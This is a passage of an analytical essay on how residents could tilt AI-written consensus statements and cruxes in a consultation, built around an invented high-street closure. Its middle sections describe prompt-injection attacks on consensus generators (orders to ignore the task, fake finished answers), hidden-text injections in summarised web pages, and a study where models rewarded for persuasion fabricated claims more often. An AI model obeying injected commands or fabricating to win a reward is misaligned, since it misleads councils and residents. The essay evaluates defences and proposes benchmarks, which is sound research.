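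The summariser would also have to work more like a mean than a median. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the initial statements weighted minorities roughly in proportion to their numbers, which looks more like averaging than like following the person in the middle. But that result describes how much each side influenced the text. It doesn't show whether a stronger version of the same opinion would have had more influence, so it doesn't confirm the worry that extreme opinions may sway the machine.

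The machine's election should limit the effect. Suppose its drafts fall at the mean and 0.3 points on either side, and each resident prefers the draft closest to their own position. With honest opinions, the drafts are at 4.9, 5.2 and 5.5, and the one at 4.9 wins because Asha, Carol and Ewan prefer it. If Carol claims 0, the drafts move to 4.1, 4.4 and 4.7, and the one at 4.7 wins with the votes of Ewan, Dev and Ben. Carol has moved the drafts by 0.8 but the winning statement by only 0.2. A chatbot that writes a single summary has no election to limit the effect.

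The last requirement is that the summariser takes strong wording at face value. A summariser with a moderation tendency might treat "totally unacceptable" as ordinary disapproval and place Carol at 3 instead of 0. An extreme participant can influence a group of AI agents. When Wan and colleagues gave one agent misinformation and a position opposed to the others', 58.9% of the final outputs in fully connected discussions contained the false information. But that agent could reply over several rounds, and the experiment shows the effect of false facts, not exaggerated opposition.

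Someone who expects the summariser to soften heated language should write more mildly than they feel, while someone who expects it to settle midway between the positions should write more strongly. A resident who doesn't know which effect is larger could easily choose the wrong tactic. Ben could test both on a copy of the model, but the better one may change with the prompt, because exaggeration can shift the result more when the prompt asks for common ground than when it asks for the range of views.

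A participant can combine them by stating an extreme position in calm language. Carol could write that she is "unable to support the closure under any arrangement", which leaves the summariser little strong language to tone down and puts her at 0. But she would have to leave out her condition about the chemist, and if the council closed the street anyway, the statement would give it no reason to let anyone drop her off at the chemist.

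## Adversarial tests of generated consensus statements

The fullest test of whether one participant can reverse a generated consensus statement uses prompt injection, not framing. In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (2025), Gudiño, Contet and colleagues took real opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments, replaced one opinion in each group with an attack, and checked whether the model's statement switched to the opposite position. They revised the study in February 2026, and its lead author, Gudiño-Rosero, later extended it in a doctoral thesis.

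The data contain 301 policy questions that begin with "Should", such as whether Britain should ban pesticides to protect bees. Gudiño and colleagues used 62 of them for the test and kept the other 239 to train a defence. Each question came with three to six opinions. The researchers made up to 80 attacked copies of each prompt by combining two kinds of injection (an order to ignore the task or a fake finished answer), two directions (for or against the proposal) and 20 texts. There were four texts for each of five rhetorical strategies, such as direct orders and emotional appeals.

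Three small models then wrote the statements: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model. Each worked directly from the list of opinions, without the Habermas Machine's sixteen drafts, election or round of critiques. The results therefore apply to a council that pastes its residents' paragraphs into a chatbot, but don't show how well the full Habermas Machine would resist the same attacks.

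To determine which side a text was on, the researchers had GPT-4o label 1,690 opinions as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous, then trained BERT, a small language model, to reproduce the labels. BERT's labels matched GPT-4o's on 98% of 600 opinions not used in training. The researchers also used BERT to label the consensus statements, which are more hedged than individual opinions, but did not report its accuracy on them.

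### Net position and agreement rate

The *net position* describes how a group divides. Each opinion that agrees with the proposal counts as 1, each that disagrees as −1 and each ambiguous one as 0, and the net position is the average. On the high street, Ben and Dev are for the closure, Asha and Carol are against it and Ewan can't decide:

net position = (1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 0) / 5 = 0

If Ewan changed his mind and supported the closure, it would rise to 0.2. Dev's condition about buses and Carol's about the chemist make no difference unless the classifier labels an opinion ambiguous because of them.

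The agreement rate is the share of statements that keep their valence after an attack. Suppose the chatbot's original statement for the five residents is ambiguous, and the council runs all 80 attacks. With invented figures, 44 of the new statements support the closure, 8 oppose it and 28 are still ambiguous:

agreement rate = 28 / 80 = 35%

Any change of valence lowers the rate, even one opposite to what the attacker wanted. Gudiño and colleagues pooled all groups with the same net position, so their rates apply to types of group, such as evenly split ones.

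They first discarded every case in which the original statement did not match the net position. A positive net position had to produce agreement, a negative one disagreement, and exactly 0 an ambiguous statement. This was meant to separate the effect of the attack from the models' ordinary errors, but it excluded 63% of Llama's statements, 60% of Apertus's and 56% of GPT-4.1 Nano's. The attack results therefore describe only the minority of cases in which the model followed the net position without an attack.

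The Habermas Machine's own statements failed to match the group's position 56% of the time, but participants still tended to prefer them to human mediators' statements. The matching rule may explain some of these failures. A group with two people for, one against and two undecided has a net position of 0.2, so the rule requires a statement in favour, although an ambiguous one would arguably describe the group better.

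### Which attacks worked

The agreement rate dropped most in evenly split groups. Attacks for or against a proposal worked best when the group leaned the other way, as one would expect if the models were following the injected texts.

Gudiño and colleagues published these results mostly as graphs. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis gives more numbers, from seven small models and 35,521 pairs of original and attacked statements. It replaces the net position with a majority rule. A side normally needs more than half of the opinions to count as the majority, or exactly half if the opposing side has fewer, and most other divisions count as ambiguous. The thesis also reports a *misalignment rate*, the share of statements whose valence changed (the reverse of the agreement rate).

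| Original statement | Direction of the attack | Statements that moved to the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | For the proposal | 79.2% |
| Against | For the proposal | 58% |
| Ambiguous | Against the proposal | 49.2% |
| For | Against the proposal | 35.3% |

The high street example falls under the ambiguous rows. The models were also easier to push towards a yes than a no, so Ben would have better odds than Asha if both tried an injection. Nobody tested why, but the moderation tendency and the models' habit of writing supportively are possible reasons.

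Direct orders and claims that agreement is impossible changed more statements than emotional appeals, false authority or invented statistics. The confidence intervals in the February version were wide, but the same pattern appeared across the thesis's larger set of models. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that rational-sounding arguments work better than emotional ones, but "rational-sounding" seems too generous for texts that mostly order the model to drop its task. The thesis offers a more convincing explanation, which is that the attacks that look most like instructions work best because the models can't reliably distinguish a participant's contribution from an operator's instruction.

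The comparison between strategies has other problems. Nearly all of the emotional texts also tell the model what the consensus statement should conclude, so the comparison is between kinds of injection rather than between emotional and rational arguments. The emotional category also varies between versions. The February version has a separate set of texts warning the model that its task is doing harm, while the thesis lists the same warnings under emotional appeals. The measure also treats one strategy differently in evenly split groups, where an attack insisting that no agreement is possible can succeed without changing the valence if the statement is already ambiguous.

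Statements about education, green policies and the regulation of consumption changed more often than those about infrastructure, taxation or public spending. However, the eight topics had an average of fewer than eight test questions each, so one or two unusual questions could produce such a difference.

To see which parties would gain from a successful attack, the researchers used a language model to find each party's position on each question in its 2024 manifesto. Attacks that favoured the positions of the Conservatives or Reform UK changed more statements than attacks that favoured those of left-wing parties such as the Greens and the Scottish National Party. In the February version, this difference appeared mainly in groups that leaned strongly one way. The thesis, which used a wider set of parties, found it in nearly all seven models. But the manifestos take no position on many of the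 questions, so each party's figure is based on a different set of proposals. Differences between those proposals could explain the gap, rather than any political preference in the models.

### The three-part defence

The first part of the defence is a detector, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, which classifies texts using written rules that the user supplies. It checked each text separately, and anything it flagged was replaced with a note that the opinion had been deleted. In a sample of 10,926 attacks and 753 genuine opinions, it flagged 99.31% of the attacks and none of the opinions. Because the sample included only 753 genuine opinions, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.4%. At that rate, about 44 genuine submissions would be deleted in a consultation the size of Canada's.

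The rules forbid participants from addressing the AI, giving it instructions or trying to bias the consensus. They explicitly allow emotional and strong political language, as long as the writer doesn't ask the model to change the consensus. They therefore allow the phrase "giving the high street back to people", and a detector that applied them perfectly would let Ben's paragraph through.

Next, the researchers replaced each remaining opinion with its valence and a few bullet points giving the person's reasons. GPT-4.1 Nano wrote the bullet points, standing in for a private model that attackers couldn't practise on. The researchers acknowledge that this step can lose nuance, invent reasons and add its own framing. It could also preserve Ben's framing if a bullet point repeats his phrase.

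Finally, they trained the summariser by reinforcement learning with Group Sequence Policy Optimization. The model wrote six answers to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Each answer had to list every participant's valence and add up the valences before giving the consensus statement. It earned points for following this format, matching the net position, and resembling the statement written without an attack. To stop bland text from scoring well on resemblance, the score subtracted the answer's similarity to an average of 3,000 other statements.

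The thesis reports how much each part contributed for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and reinforcement learning | 20.2% |

More than half of the total improvement came from the last step. Two existing defences that train a model to resist injections did little better than the detector, leaving 46 to 47% of statements misaligned. Giving the model a calculator to count the valences, without training it, lowered the rate to 29.6%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from counting opinions correctly, and less from recognising attacks.

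In the February version, the full defence stopped every attack that argued for the proposal when the group leaned against it, and every attack that argued against the proposal when the group leaned in favour. In groups with a clear lean, almost all the remaining failures were statements that became ambiguous. But in evenly split groups, the defended model still turned some ambiguous statements into clear agreement or disagreement. In these groups, the detector and structured opinions without the training sometimes did worse than no defence.

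The defence also changed statements when nobody had attacked. Gudiño and colleagues report that this happened less than 20% of the time for most net positions, but roughly 55 to 80% of the time near −0.5, or about 55% with ambiguous cases excluded. They describe −0.5 as the most contested position, even though a group with three people against and one in favour has that net position and isn't closely divided. A group of five can't have a net position of exactly −0.5, so the peak may rest on relatively few groups. The thesis gives an overall rate of about 15%.

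A more basic objection is that the training replaces consensus with majority rule, because its instructions require the statement to reflect whichever side has more people. If Ewan joined Ben and Dev, the defended model would probably recommend the closure, perhaps with safeguards for Asha and Carol, even though they oppose this "consensus". A council may prefer this to a statement that one resident can manipulate. But a vote would produce much the same result, and residents wouldn't have to write out their views.

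### How much the attacks changed

The published rates probably exaggerate the effect of the injected commands. Suppose an attack in favour of the closure overwrites Asha's paragraph. If the summariser ignores the attack, the four remaining honest opinions have a net position of 0.25. If it treats the attack as an ordinary opinion from someone who likes the plan, the net position is 0.4. Either way, a faithful summary should now lean towards the closure, yet that counts as a successful attack in the agreement rate.

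If the same attack overwrites Ben's paragraph, ignoring it gives a net position of −0.25, and reading it as an ordinary opinion leaves the position at 0. So the size of the problem depends on whose opinion disappears, and Gudiño and colleagues don't explain how they chose which opinion to overwrite.

Evenly split groups would look more vulnerable than others for this reason alone. If four of five people support a proposal and one is undecided, the net position is 0.8. Replacing a supporter with an opponent lowers it to 0.4, so the verdict stays the same. In a group with a net position of 0, replacing one person can change the verdict.

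The no-attack baseline is also too favourable. The researchers set its agreement rate at 100% because they had selected only original statements that matched the tally. They don't report how often rerunning the model on the same opinions, or on a harmless paraphrase of one of them, would have changed the valence. A model that often fails to follow the tally might well match it on one run and miss it on the next.

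These problems appear to be large, because the detector removed 99.3% of the injected texts but the misalignment rate fell only from 57.9% to 47.7%. If the commands had caused most of the changes, removing nearly all of them should have brought the rate close to zero. Gudiño-Rosero recalculated the majority without the deleted opinion, so the missing opinion is unlikely to explain all of the remaining misalignment. The most likely explanation for the rest is that Llama 3.1 8B is bad at following a tally, even without an attacker.

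Still, the attacks had some effect, because their direction mattered. When the attacks supported a proposal, 79.2% of the ambiguous statements came out in favour, so at most 20.8% came out against. When the attacks opposed it, 49.2% came out against. Reversing the direction therefore increased the share of statements against the proposal by at least 28 percentage points. Some of that increase may come from models treating the attack as an ordinary opinion. Researchers could measure how much by replacing the same person's paragraph with an honest one that takes the attacker's side.

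### Why the results don't settle the question of framing

Almost every injected text in the study contains a command, and Ben's phrase doesn't. A model could become very good at ignoring commands in participants' texts and still repeat Ben's phrase, since its task is to repeat what participants say. A model that obeys commands might even be less likely to repeat his phrase than one that ignores them, though there is no obvious reason to expect this.

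The measure is also too coarse, because a statement can lean further toward one side without changing its valence. If the chatbot first writes that residents are divided about closing the street, and then that they are divided about getting their street back, the agreement rate is still 100%.

The most useful finding for framing is the sensitivity of evenly split groups, even if part of it is arithmetic. A small tilt could matter more when a council's residents are evenly divided, because the council then faces a close decision. But the study can't show whether rewording an argument tilts the summaries for evenly split groups more than those for other groups.

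### Other attacks on summaries

Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, tried changes that contain no commands. They altered the first two or three sentences of the first document in a set, because summarisers tended to rely heavily on opening sentences. Their eleven kinds of change included typing errors, lookalike characters, synonyms, paraphrases and moving the whole document to the end. They targeted three older summarisation models and the chatbots of the time, including GPT-3.5.

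An attack succeeded if the altered sentences did not appear in the summary. The imagined attacker plants false stories in several news outlets and wants them to be left out of a fact-checker's summaries, whereas Ben wants his words to appear in the summary. The synonym and paraphrase attacks are still relevant because they change the wording while roughly keeping the meaning. But testing whether a sentence disappears doesn't measure whether the summary leans further to one side. A summariser that rewrites everything in its own words could also drop a sentence's wording but keep its content.

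Attackers can also hide commands where people won't see them. In one experiment, researchers put instructions into parts of web pages that browsers don't normally display, such as the text descriptions of images, and asked two models to summarise the pages. The hidden text noticeably changed more than 29% of the summaries by Llama 4 Scout and 15% of those by Google's Gemma 9B. A council can prevent most of these attacks by accepting only plain text, but that wouldn't affect Ben's phrase, which is in the visible text.

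A campaign group might train a model to write persuasive submissions instead of wording them by hand. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports on two small Qwen3 models rewarded only for how far they shifted another party's belief. After training, the models fabricated more than four times as often per game as before, and their use of misaligned strategies rose by more than 25%. A model rewarded only for tilting a summary could also learn to fabricate, and its submissions might then work very well because of invented facts rather than framing.

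An attacker can also adapt to the target model's responses. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a persuader model tries to reverse a judge model's verdict over up to ten turns. It sees the judge's instructions and the whole conversation, so it can aim each message at the reason the judge just gave. The closest Ben could come to this is practising on a copy of the chatbot.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that Ben could skip the practice and simply write what would persuade a person. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite objections, and mark the replies that changed their minds. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models read each reply and judged, in the role of the original poster, whether it would change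 their view. Agreement with the real posters was slight, with a kappa from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 41.67% of people but an average of 24.34% of the models. This is weak support for the finding that emotional injections work less well, because only about 60 replies were purely emotional. The models were more persuaded than people by arguments that combined an appeal to credibility with other appeals. People responded better to confident wording and to ideas missing from the original post, whereas the models responded better to replies that stayed close to the post's vocabulary. Replies with more words such as "we" and "our" did worse with the models, but such words made no clear difference for people.

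These are associations between different replies, since nobody reworded a reply while keeping its claims the same. A summariser also isn't asked to change its mind. When Chen and colleagues had the models predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, every model became harder to persuade, and arguments based on reasoning lost more of their effect than arguments without it. So the instructions to the model can change which style works best. Ben's sense of what would persuade his neighbours is a poor guide to what would change the summary, and neither this study nor the injection tests can replace testing different wordings on the summariser.

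### A benchmark for framing

None of these tests combines rewording of a fixed set of claims, opinions from several people and a graded measure of how far the output leans to one side. A benchmark that does could start from the same Habermas Machine data. For each group, researchers would pick one person on each side and reduce that person's opinion to a plain list of position, reasons and conditions. Writers would then turn each list into several versions of similar length.

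| Version | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Plain paragraph, summarised repeatedly | Ordinary variation between runs |
| Several harmless paraphrases | Sensitivity to any change of wording |
| Loaded names and presuppositions | The effect of phrases like "giving back" |
| Same sentences in a different order | The effect of emphasis |
| Calm, official wording | Whether measured language survives better than heated language |
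| Injected command | Whether the test can detect an attack known to work |

Checkers who don't know the purpose of each version would list its claims, and the researchers would throw out any version whose claims differ from the original's. This check is essential if a model writes the attacks, because models trained to persuade readily invent claims. It would also exclude versions that overstate a position, which would need a separate test.

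Fixed rewordings would show how much an ordinary resident might influence the statement. To simulate a more determined resident, an attacking model could test thirty wordings on a practice summariser, using made-up opinions from other residents, and submit the most effective one. The researchers would then measure that wording's effect in real groups that played no part in choosing it, with a different prompt and preferably a different summariser. If the advantage disappears, testing wordings in advance is less of a threat than it seems.

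The summarisers should include the large models that governments and platforms use now, since the injection study tested only small ones. Each should write some statements of common ground and some summaries of the range of views. At least one should also choose among several drafts by a simulated election, to test whether that procedure weakens a loaded phrase or only selects among drafts that all contain it.

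For every version, judges would score the lean of each summary, and the researchers would calculate the excess shift. They would also record whether the summary kept the phrase, whether it attributed the phrase to anyone, and how much of the other side's case it retained. Readers who had seen none of the opinions would then say whether the summary seemed neutral, because a small shift that readers miss is a more serious failure than a large one they notice at once.

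The number of groups matters more than the number of summaries. Suppose the measured excess shift varies between groups with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 62 independent groups, the standard error of the average is about 0.04, so the benchmark would have a good chance of detecting a shift of about 0.11 on the scale from −1 to 1. With 200 groups, it could detect a shift of about 0.06. Twenty summaries of each of the six versions for 200 groups would come to 24,000 per summariser, or somewhat more with several paraphrases. That is a lot, but Gudiño-Rosero has already compared more than 35,000 pairs of statements.

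Researchers should report the largest reliable shift as well as the average. If nineteen rewordings have no effect and the twentieth moves the summary by 0.3, the average shift is only 0.015, but an attacker needs only the one that works. To keep chance from inflating the largest shift, researchers would choose the strongest wording using half of the groups and measure its effect on the other half.

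The researchers would also have to decide what to publish. Gudiño and colleagues printed their attack texts in full, so others can repeat the experiment and operators can train detectors on the texts. A list of phrases that reliably tilt summaries would be more awkward to publish, because an operator can't delete every submission that uses one without also deleting sincere opinions. The researchers could publish the plain opinions, the types of rewording and the measured shifts, and share the strongest wordings only with people who run or study these systems.

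## How the wording of a crux can be steered

If a consensus statement repeats Ben's phrase, Asha can complain that it doesn't represent her. She has less reason to complain about a crux, because about half the group is supposed to reject it. If she objects to the phrase "giving the street back" in a crux, her objection looks like ordinary disagreement.

### Double crux

The term comes from *double crux*, a technique for two people who disagree. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, developed it for its workshops, and its instructor Duncan Sabien explained it in an essay in 2017. Suppose one person thinks middle-school students should wear uniforms and another thinks they shouldn't. They look for a second statement that meets three conditions:

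- They disagree about this statement too.
- The supporter of uniforms would change their mind if it turned out to be false.
- The opponent would change their mind if it turned out to be true.

In Sabien's example, the crux is that uniforms reduce class distinctions because rich and poor students can't judge each other by their clothes. Ideally, the crux is more concrete than the original statement and easier to check. Once the two people find it, they agree on what evidence would settle their argument.

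*The Basic Double Crux pattern* (Tyre, 2020) describes four steps for a facilitator. In its deliberately silly example, Barbra is against tea because she thinks it causes cancer, and Alex loves tea. The facilitator checks that he has understood Barbra, then asks whether she would accept tea if it didn't cause cancer, and she says she would. He asks Alex whether he thinks tea causes cancer, and Alex says he doesn't. He then asks whether Alex would turn against tea if it did, and Alex says he would. The facilitator has to ask these questions because only Barbra and Alex can say what would change their minds.

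They also have to answer honestly. Sabien notes that people in an argument have a reason to hide what their beliefs depend on, so that opponents can't attack it. Dev might leave his condition for the buses out of his paragraph if he thought it would weaken his side, and then no summariser could find it there.

### A statement that splits the group

*Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a 2024 prototype of the crux feature in Talk to the City (T3C). The developers wanted statements that determine which side a person takes, but they prompted the model only for the statement that would best split the participants. A statement can split a group without affecting anyone's conclusion.

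For example, suppose Asha and Carol agree with the statement "The council has treated drivers unfairly in recent years," while Ben and Dev disagree. The statement splits the group evenly, but Asha would still fear for her bakery if she learned that the council had always been fair to drivers, and Ben would still worry about his children if he learned that it had been unfair.

A model looking for a crux that splits participants evenly can also miss a fact that decides one person's view. Carol's view depends on whether the council would still let someone drop her at the chemist. Nobody else has a reason to dispute this, so the model would probably ignore the one fact that could change her mind.

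The statement that shops would lose more trade than they gain is better, but it may still not be a double crux. LessWrong's *Double-Crux* defines a crux as any fact that would change one person's conclusion, and a double crux as one that would change both people's conclusions. Asha might accept the closure if her trade were safe, but Ben might want it even if shops suffered, because his reason is the walk to school. His paragraph doesn't settle this, but a council could ask him.

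The easiest way to split a group is to restate the dispute. A reader who tried Tyre's method with someone he disagreed with about whether advertising does more harm than good arrived with them at the question of how bad its bad parts are, which he felt only restated the disagreement. The prototype produced similar statements from essays about AI, including one that AI development "should be aggressively pursued despite the potential risks". Readers can learn from that statement who is on which side, but not why.

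### Talk to the City's method

In Talk to the City, a model first sorts people's comments into topics and subtopics and extracts short claims, each linked to a quotation. At the crux stage, the model takes the claims in one subtopic, labelled with the participants' names, and writes one crux. It also lists who would agree and who would disagree, and explains its choice.

The model writes the crux from the extracted claims, not from the original paragraphs. Ben's phrase therefore reaches the crux only if the model keeps it both when extracting his claims and when writing the crux. That should remove some loaded wording. But if "Giving the high street back to people would make the walk to school safer" is extracted as a claim, it may be one of only a few sentences on the subject that the model is given when it writes the crux.

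The prototype's default view starts with the subtopic that has the most claims. A participant might therefore move the safety subtopic to the top by making five short points about it instead of one long one, although nobody has tested this. The developers also offer a view that ranks cruxes by how many people took a side.

They then compare the cruxes in a *controversy matrix*. For each pair of cruxes, each participant gets a score of 0 if they take the same side on both, 1 if they agree with one and disagree with the other, and 0.5 if their view on either is unknown. The developers don't specify whether they add or average these scores, but the pairs rank the same either way.

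Here is one entry, with invented views for four residents:

| | "Shops would lose more trade than they gain" | "The walk to school would be much safer" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Agrees | Disagrees | 1 |
| Ben | Disagrees | Agrees | 1 |
| Carol | Agrees | Agrees | 0 |
| Dev | Disagrees | Unknown | 0.5 |

The total is 2.5 out of 4, or an average of 0.625. High scores should identify the pairs of cruxes where opinions differ most.

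But the score depends on whether the model phrases each crux positively or negatively. If it writes "Shops would not lose more trade than they gain", everyone with a view on trade switches sides, even though their views are the same. Asha and Ben now score 0, Carol scores 1 and Dev still scores 0.5, so the total falls to 1.5. Reversing a crux turns a total of *s* for *n* people into *n* − *s*. A pair on which nobody had expressed a view would score 2, so it would rank above a real disagreement whose crux was phrased the other way.

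A participant could therefore affect which disputes look most important by influencing whether the crux describes a loss or a gain. For instance, if most claims about trade mention new customers, the model may write a crux about gains. This is an inference from the formula, and the prototype's developers did not test it.

Current *Talk to the City* reports may also no longer use the same prompt, scores or matrix. A September 2025 copy of the AI Objectives Institute's public code page for the tool describes the tree of topics and claims but not the crux feature.

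### Quoting an opponent

The developers found a more basic error, a misattributed opinion, when they ran the prototype on essays about AI. The prototype listed Katja Grace, who has written about the risks of AI, as disagreeing with a crux on the grounds that working on AI capabilities is crucial for learning about alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). The developers traced this claim to a sentence in her essay, in a list of other people's opinions that she was addressing.

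A quotation check wouldn't catch this mistake. According to the project's website, *Talk to the City*, readers can trace every theme to participants' own words. Grace did write those words, so a reader who followed the link would find a real quotation and would notice the mistake only by reading the text around it.

The model could make the same error with Asha if she wrote, "Supporters claim that a car-free street would bring in more shoppers, but most of my regulars come by car." It might extract only the claim about more shoppers and list her among those who think trade would grow. The split on trade would then change from two against two to three against one, and the model might replace that crux with one that divides the group more evenly. People who ignored the other side's arguments would avoid this risk, so the process would discourage participants from answering each other when it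 should encourage them to.

People can also spread an opponent's wording by quoting it. Suppose Ben's campaign puts up posters that call the plan "giving the street back", and Asha writes that "giving the street back" is a nice name for closing her bakery. Ben's phrase now appears in texts from both sides, so a model could easily treat it as the normal name for the plan.

A better extraction prompt might prevent some of these errors. *CIG* (2026), a study of how much new information people add in deliberative discussions, uses a prompt that removes verbs such as "states" and "suggests" except when a speaker reports someone else's view. With that rule, Asha's claim could remain "Supporters claim that a car-free street would bring in more shoppers".

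The same prompt removes hedges such as "I think" and "maybe", so Ewan's "maybe the traffic will move to my street" would become a flat prediction. It also calls for implied claims that a listener would confidently infer, so something Ben presupposes could become a separate claim, such as "The high street used to belong to people". That might give his point more weight, but the claim would have his name beside it, and Asha could at least see it and dispute it.

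### Three wordings of one crux

Suppose Asha and Carol expect the closure to hurt trade, while Ben and Dev don't. A fairly plain crux would be "Closing the high street to cars would cost its shops more trade than it brings in." Each of these alternatives would divide the four residents in the same way:

| Crux | What differs from the plain version | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| "Giving the high street back to people would cost its shops more trade than it brings in." | Presupposition | For the closure |
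| "The high street should stay open to cars until the council proves that shops would not lose trade." | Burden of proof | Against the closure |
| "A ban on drivers would cost the high street's shops more trade than it brings in." | Naming | Against the closure |

If the crux is worded with "giving back", Asha can state her concern about trade only by agreeing with a sentence that treats the closure as returning the street to its owners. If it is worded with "a ban on drivers", Ben has to defend a prohibition that affects drivers, whereas "a car-free street" would describe the result he wants.

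The wording about proof lets the opponents win whenever the evidence is unclear, as it probably would be before a trial. The council could reverse this by asking whether it should close the street unless traders prove they would lose money. This changes the substance of the question, because residents now have to decide what the council should do while nobody knows the effect on trade. If Ben rewrote his own paragraph this way, he would change his claims. But no resident wrote the crux, so the model can choose either question and nobody will notice, because there is no original to compare it with.

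The prototype's scores can't show any of these differences. The prototype scores agreement as 0.5, disagreement as 1 and no known view as 0, so Asha and Carol get 0.5 and Ben and Dev get 1 with all three wordings. The controversy matrix doesn't change either, because it uses only the sides people take.

The loaded wording is more likely to affect people who haven't taken a side, such as Ewan and the councillors. Ewan has no view on trade, but he might readily agree that the council should wait for proof. If the council put that crux to a vote, the result could make opposition to the closure look stronger than it is.

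A real vote might also reveal a problem with the wording. Asha could reject the sentence about "giving the street back" because she dislikes the phrase, even though she agrees about trade. The prototype wouldn't detect this because it predicts her side from her claims instead of asking her to vote on the finished crux.

Researchers could measure the tilt by showing each wording to a different group of undecided readers and asking whether they support the closure. With 200 readers per wording and support near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about five percentage points. The test would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points, but would need many more readers to detect a small one.

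### Predicting a crux in advance

A council might try to avoid this by asking a model what the dispute depends on before anyone writes in. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) tested something similar with forecasts. The researchers had models forecast the same event many times, and defined a crux as a question on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. The disagreement was between runs of a model, not between people.

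The researchers used 59 college basketball games, with nine forecasts each, and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, with about 30 forecasts each. For the basketball games, the model that wrote the forecasts first read the same scouting reports and predicted where the forecasts would disagree. The researchers also extracted cruxes from a single forecast, and from every pair of forecasts by looking for factual questions on which the two disagreed.

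To compare the methods, the researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each list, grouped those with the same meaning, and counted how many groups contained cruxes from both lists. They then shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and counted again. If the lists covered much the same questions, shuffling would change the count little.

| Source | Groups with both predicted and actual cruxes | After shuffling |
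|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The models' predicted cruxes were mostly different from the questions on which their forecasts later disagreed. For one game, a predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts disagreed about details such as how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. Cruxes from a single forecast came closer to the actual disagreements. For basketball, 18.8% of groups contained cruxes from both lists, compared with 25.1% after shuffling, and for Metaculus the two figures were about the same.

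Reber and colleagues describe the predictions as worse than a random shuffle, which makes them sound worse than guessing. But the shuffle only redistributes cruxes that the models had already found, instead of generating guesses. A result below the shuffle's shows that the two lists differ systematically, not that the predicted cruxes were bad questions.

Some of the difference came from how detailed the predictions were. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions on the basketball games, the gap between the real and shuffled figures fell from 24.7 to 16.4 points, though the real overlap stayed at about 17%. The automatic matching is also hard to check. In a sample of 2,000 pairs of cruxes, a judge model found only 34 matches, and only three of those paired a predicted crux with an actual one. Three is too few to measure how well the method recognises the matches that decide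 the result.

The method also does not measure how much each crux matters, since it counts them all equally. A separate benchmark, CruxBench, measures this by how far a prediction market moves once the answer to a crux is known. Reber and colleagues report that even the strongest model scored only slightly above a baseline that picked the moment of the answer at random.

The researchers' prompts included an instruction to state a crux as "a neutral yes/no question about an objective, verifiable fact". That instruction would rule out the crux about what the council should do until it has proof. It might also discourage "giving the street back", but a question can concern a verifiable fact and still presuppose something. For example, "Would giving the high street back to people reduce shops' takings?" has a yes-or-no answer that the council could check after a trial.

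Reber and colleagues didn't measure whether the cruxes were neutral, and their matching method couldn't have shown whether they were. They wanted to know whether two questions had the same answer, so they told the matching model to ignore differences in wording. This was sensible for their purpose, but a plain crux and a loaded version of it would count as the same crux.

### Evidence from consensus statements

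Neither the prototype's developers nor Reber and colleagues tested attacks on a crux, and no adversarial test of generated cruxes seems to have been published. The argument that Ben could tilt a crux relies on how the method works and on results from other kinds of summary.

Prompt injection is probably a risk here too, since the model reads participants' texts to extract claims. But the agreement rate that Gudiño and colleagues used would be a poor measure of the damage, because a crux can change from "shops would lose trade" to "shops would not lose trade" and still divide the same people.

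There is also some reason to expect ordinary framing to survive in a crux, because the spin in medical abstracts and most of the slant in news articles survived summarising or rewriting. Extracting a short claim may remove more of the slant than summarising or rewriting does, especially if the slant is in the order of the sentences. But a name such as "giving the street back" can fit into even a very short claim.

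A model writing a crux is less likely to favour moderate wording, because it has to find a statement that the two sides can't both accept. It might choose a sharp sentence over a measured one, in which case "this will kill my bakery" could have more influence on a crux than on a consensus statement, and Ben's official tone could be a disadvantage.

Unusual reasons may do worse, because ordinary summaries already give them slightly less weight and the prototype produces only one crux per subtopic. If nobody else mentions being dropped at the chemist, Carol's condition can't divide the group evenly, however well she words it.

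## Defences and what each one leaves open

Detectors for injected commands do not catch Ben's phrase. Most of the other available defences aim to make summaries fairer or more accurate. Nobody seems to have measured how much any of them reduces a framing shift, so a council has to judge them by how they work and by tests of related problems.

### Shuffling the inputs

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, assembled 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, with one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders. The overview was closer in meaning to an article when that article came first than when it came second or third, by 0.021 to 0.038 on BERTScore. Position explained only 4 to 7% of the variation in these scores,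 and separate measures of shared wording and factual support showed no significant effect.

Older studies disagree about the effect of input order, partly because they measure different things. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) found that order did not significantly affect summary quality, except on one dataset. But *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) found that fairness can change while quality stays the same. When the input grouped posts by dialect, summaries favoured whichever group came first, and shuffling the posts gave the smallest gap between groups. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023) put the same medical studies in 100 different orders and found that the order could change whether a summary reported a significant result.

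The order of the comments had no consistent effect in the tests on long lists, but it may matter more when there are only a few texts.

Shuffling once gives each resident an equal chance of going first, but whoever does go first may still benefit. With five residents, the council could generate five drafts and put a different person first in each. Neither method changes Ben's phrase or the order of sentences within his paragraph.

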